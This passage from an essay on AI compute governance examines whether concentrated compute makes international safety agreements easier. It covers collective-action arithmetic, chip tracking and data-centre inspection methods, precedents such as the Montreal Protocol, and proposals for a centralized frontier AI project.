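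Even complete figures for five labs would prove little. If compute and caution were unrelated, the two rankings would still match perfectly one time in 120, and nobody is sure of the compute ranking. Following one lab as its compute changes would be more informative. Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX in 2026 and could lose them in 2027. If a lead makes a lab more careful, Anthropic's testing should have become longer or more thorough after it gained the chips, relative to testing at labs whose compute changed less. The government's intervention in June complicates that comparison because it changed Anthropic's safeguards for reasons unrelated to compute.

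## Whether few compute holders make a safety agreement easier

The heads of several leading labs have said they would slow down if their competitors did too. They would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone kept it. Concentrated compute could help with both, because there are fewer parties to persuade and fewer sites to inspect. But an agreement among a few large holders can fail if one of them refuses.

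### How many have to join

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide something that all their members want. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but gets only part of the benefit, and it shares in what the others provide even if it contributes nothing. Small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Sometimes one member gains so much that it would provide everything alone.

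Suppose that restraint by every compute holder would be worth 100 to them in total and would cost them 50, with each holder's part of both proportional to its share of compute. If only some hold back, the benefit shrinks in line with S, the fraction of compute they control together. A participant with a fraction s of the compute then gains

s × (100 × S − 50)

Restraint therefore pays once the participants have more than half of the compute.

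| Compute holders | Fewest that must join | Gain for each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty with 2% each | 26 | 0.04 |
| Five with 20% each | 3 | 2 |
| One with 55%, the rest small | 1 | 2.75 |

With fifty holders, even a small expense for negotiation or inspection would wipe out the gain from an agreement, whereas with five the gain is large enough to justify some expense. If one of the three participants left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose its gain of 2. That threat keeps the three together but doesn't bring in the others, because a fourth participant would gain 6 by joining and 12 by staying out while the three continue. A small group can therefore reach an agreement more easily, though not necessarily one that includes every holder.

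The last row of the table illustrates hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly world economy needs a dominant state. The theory grew out of the work of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued that the Depression was so deep partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that a few states can cooperate without a dominant one if they gain enough together, as the three holders do. He also pointed out that a dominant state may make the others contribute to an order that mainly serves its own interests.

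About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In the example, restraint by American holders alone would bring a benefit of 75 and a loss of 50 per unit of compute share, for a net gain of 25. The US government has nevertheless imposed no such restraint. The example leaves out rivalry, since it assumes that a holder who continues takes nothing from those who stop. If American officials think the United States would lose more than 25 by letting China catch up, they will not hold back unless China does too.

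### Why compute suits monitoring

Parties can deter each other from breaking an agreement by threatening to stop cooperating too, but only if they can see what the others are doing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities sharing a resource did best when they were small and had clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because verification is impossible and entry is cheap. That may be true of small models, but training frontier models takes a lot of compute, which is expensive and hard to hide.

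Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute a good target for rules:

- It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Only about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.
- It is excludable, because whoever has the chips can disconnect a user, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once.
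- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- A concentrated supply chain produces it.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. Once an algorithm is published, for example, anyone can copy it, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Trained models are also easy to copy, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on how companies develop models as well as on how people use them.

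Compute may become harder to govern. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 80,000 H100s to train today would take 10,000 in two years. A fixed limit on training compute would then miss models as capable as the ones it once covered, and a lower limit would require inspectors to watch many more sites.

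### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by task: bringing new chips into monitored data centres, finding hidden chips, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. It finds that the proposals concentrate on preventing misuse, although finding hidden chips is likely to become impossible first.

Concentration helps most with new chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count every AI chip and track it to a data centre, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the same plants. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry is a proposal, but Epoch AI has already identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace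 all but about a million of the rest.

Chips can also go missing after they leave the factory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of checking where a chip is, and only physical inspection and ping-based verification met their standards for accuracy and security. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

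*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia H100s. No American law requires these checks yet. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, which would require them, might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Senators were still considering the Act in November. The semiconductor industry's association had called location checks "potentially infeasible" in March. However, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff told him they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

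How easy it is to find chips that are already hidden depends on the size of the site. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten describe as visible from outside each site, and how long the site would need for a training run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
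| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unless someone has disguised them. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Proposed bans on large training runs have thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors would have months to find a site near the edge of what they can detect before it exceeded a limit of 10²⁶, but a site that looks like a hospital could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within a month.

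Inspectors could begin with familiar methods at a data centre that its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could set up joint monitoring of the gates within two years, with the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. Inspectors would also install cameras to check that nobody removed or altered chips.

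Checking what the chips are doing without exposing a lab's secrets is harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every cable into a data centre and records a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but would change if the data did. Inspectors could later pick records at random and have a secure facility compare the operator's stored data with the fingerprints. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

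1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would expose at least one false record with 96% probability, however many records there were. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device exists only as a specification. It would not stop a secret computation inside the data centre, though it should make the results hard to send out.

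Researchers have tested some checks on training itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a chip's current with recordings of its declared work and caught nearly all undeclared training. The check needs honest recordings, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, though further checks help.

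Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. In May, Senator Warner's office (2026) announced that the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine whistleblowing and interviews with intelligence work, security features in chips, network monitors and physical sensors. They expect that cheats could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress on them.

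Even complete checks at declared sites would leave gaps. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors could review training methods and data at large clusters, but a violator could develop new methods in a small secret data centre. A model could also comply with the rules and still be unsafe. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other, and what would happen if one caught the other cheating.

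### Why few holders can block an agreement

A holder that knows the others cannot do without it can demand something in return for joining. In the example with five holders, suppose two have refused. Each of the remaining three gains 2 from the agreement, so any one of them could demand up to 4 from the other two. If two of them try this, the agreement fails. Olson saw the same danger in industries that try to fix prices, where one company that stays out can spoil the arrangement for the rest. The United States has an even stronger position. Everyone else combined has about a quarter of the compute, half of what the example requires, so no agreement of this kind can work without the United States.

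Cheating by one party also does more damage in a small group. If fifty equal holders all joined an agreement and one cheated, the rest would lose 2% of the benefit, but with five holders they would lose 20%. Cheating on that scale is at least easier to detect.

Competition law can discourage labs from agreeing on restraint among themselves, and a good motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs may therefore avoid even discussing a joint delay. A government can remove this obstacle by ordering the delay itself or by passing an exemption.

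The companies that help write a standard may also design it to keep out competitors. An $8 million audit is trivial for a lab with $10 billion in revenue, but it would take 40% of a $20 million company's revenue. A rule that applies only above a high level of training compute avoids this problem by exempting small developers, but it still lets the largest labs choose tests that their own models already pass.

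States outside the negotiations may reject the resulting rules as illegitimate. Belfield expects a chip agreement to attract the same criticism as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly allows some countries a dangerous technology and denies it to others. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it. Without frontier compute, they could not break a limit on training, but they could host evaders or resell chips, so an agreement among a few compute holders is easier to sign than to enforce worldwide.

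### Three earlier agreements

The nuclear, ozone and money-laundering regimes each depended on a few suppliers or one dominant state, and these actors wanted the agreement for their own reasons.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They wanted to keep selling reactors without spreading weapons or losing sales to less careful exporters. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

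Belfield points out that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in chip production have one to three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so buyers cannot stockpile them and must stay on good terms with suppliers. But chips are harder to control once in use. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, but the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a thief can copy the finished model. Inspections of declared sites also missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, and a data centre would be easier to hide.

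The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Chesterman considers it arguably the most successful environmental agreement ever. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation but began supporting international limits in 1986. The company expected American rules anyway, wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones, and could hope to sell substitutes. The protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, a threshold like the one in the example above. Members restricted trade with non-members to discourage free riding. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help.

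A safety agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's threshold, trade restrictions and fund. But CFCs were only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and its customers could switch to other chemicals. A frontier lab has no other product to sell if it stops developing models, and no government thought that CFCs would decide the balance of power. Scientists could also detect cheating on the protocol by measuring the air, which wouldn't reveal secret training. In 2018 they noticed that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China.

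Rules against money laundering spread with more pressure. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and since 2000 it has published lists of countries that fall short of its standards. The United States added its own threat in 2001, when Congress let the Treasury bar foreign banks from holding accounts at American banks. Most foreign banks need those accounts to make dollar payments. In return for complying, other countries mainly kept their access to the financial system, and they had little say over the rules. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to them.

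Access to dollars is more like access to the cloud, which a supplier can withdraw at once, than like owning chips. The banking example also shows how a dominant state can exempt itself. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted anonymous companies, and found that providers in tax havens followed the identity rules more often than providers in rich countries such as the United States. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. An American-led AI regime could similarly be strict with foreign buyers of compute and lenient with the American labs that use most of it.

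### A single project for frontier AI

Some proposals would concentrate compute further so that fewer developers race each other. Belfield describes a project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. It would be based on the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner countries share the cost and get access to the technology according to what they pay. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

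Belfield ranks the allied project against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and protection against misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements and do not show how large the differences are. They also depend on the allies having a real say. After the June order against Anthropic, allies would want more than a promise of consultation. They would have a veto if the chips started a large training run only after every partner had approved it. Frontier chips do not yet have this control, and if they did, each partner could use its veto to win unrelated concessions.

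*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safety measures for an AGI project under direct US government control, without arguing for or against such a project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate division would prepare for foreign threats and for attempts by insiders to seize power.

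These safeguards could restrain a reckless manager, but they would do less against a president determined to use the project for political ends. They would also have to replace the checks that separate compute holders provide. In 2026 Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5, and Anthropic could sue the Pentagon. A government project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes and no owner to take the government to court.

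A single project would end the race among the labs that joined it, but it could make the race with China worse. Beijing might see the project as an attempt to gain a decisive lead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for sabotage and military threats. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, when the project's lead could be larger and its promises of restraint could be harder to believe.

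Governments could instead run inspections jointly and leave training to separate labs. This would concentrate less power than a joint project, but inspectors would still learn a great deal about every lab and might be able to shut one down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could use the system against a rival on its own. The labs would still compete, so the governments would first have to agree on a limit for the inspectors to enforce.
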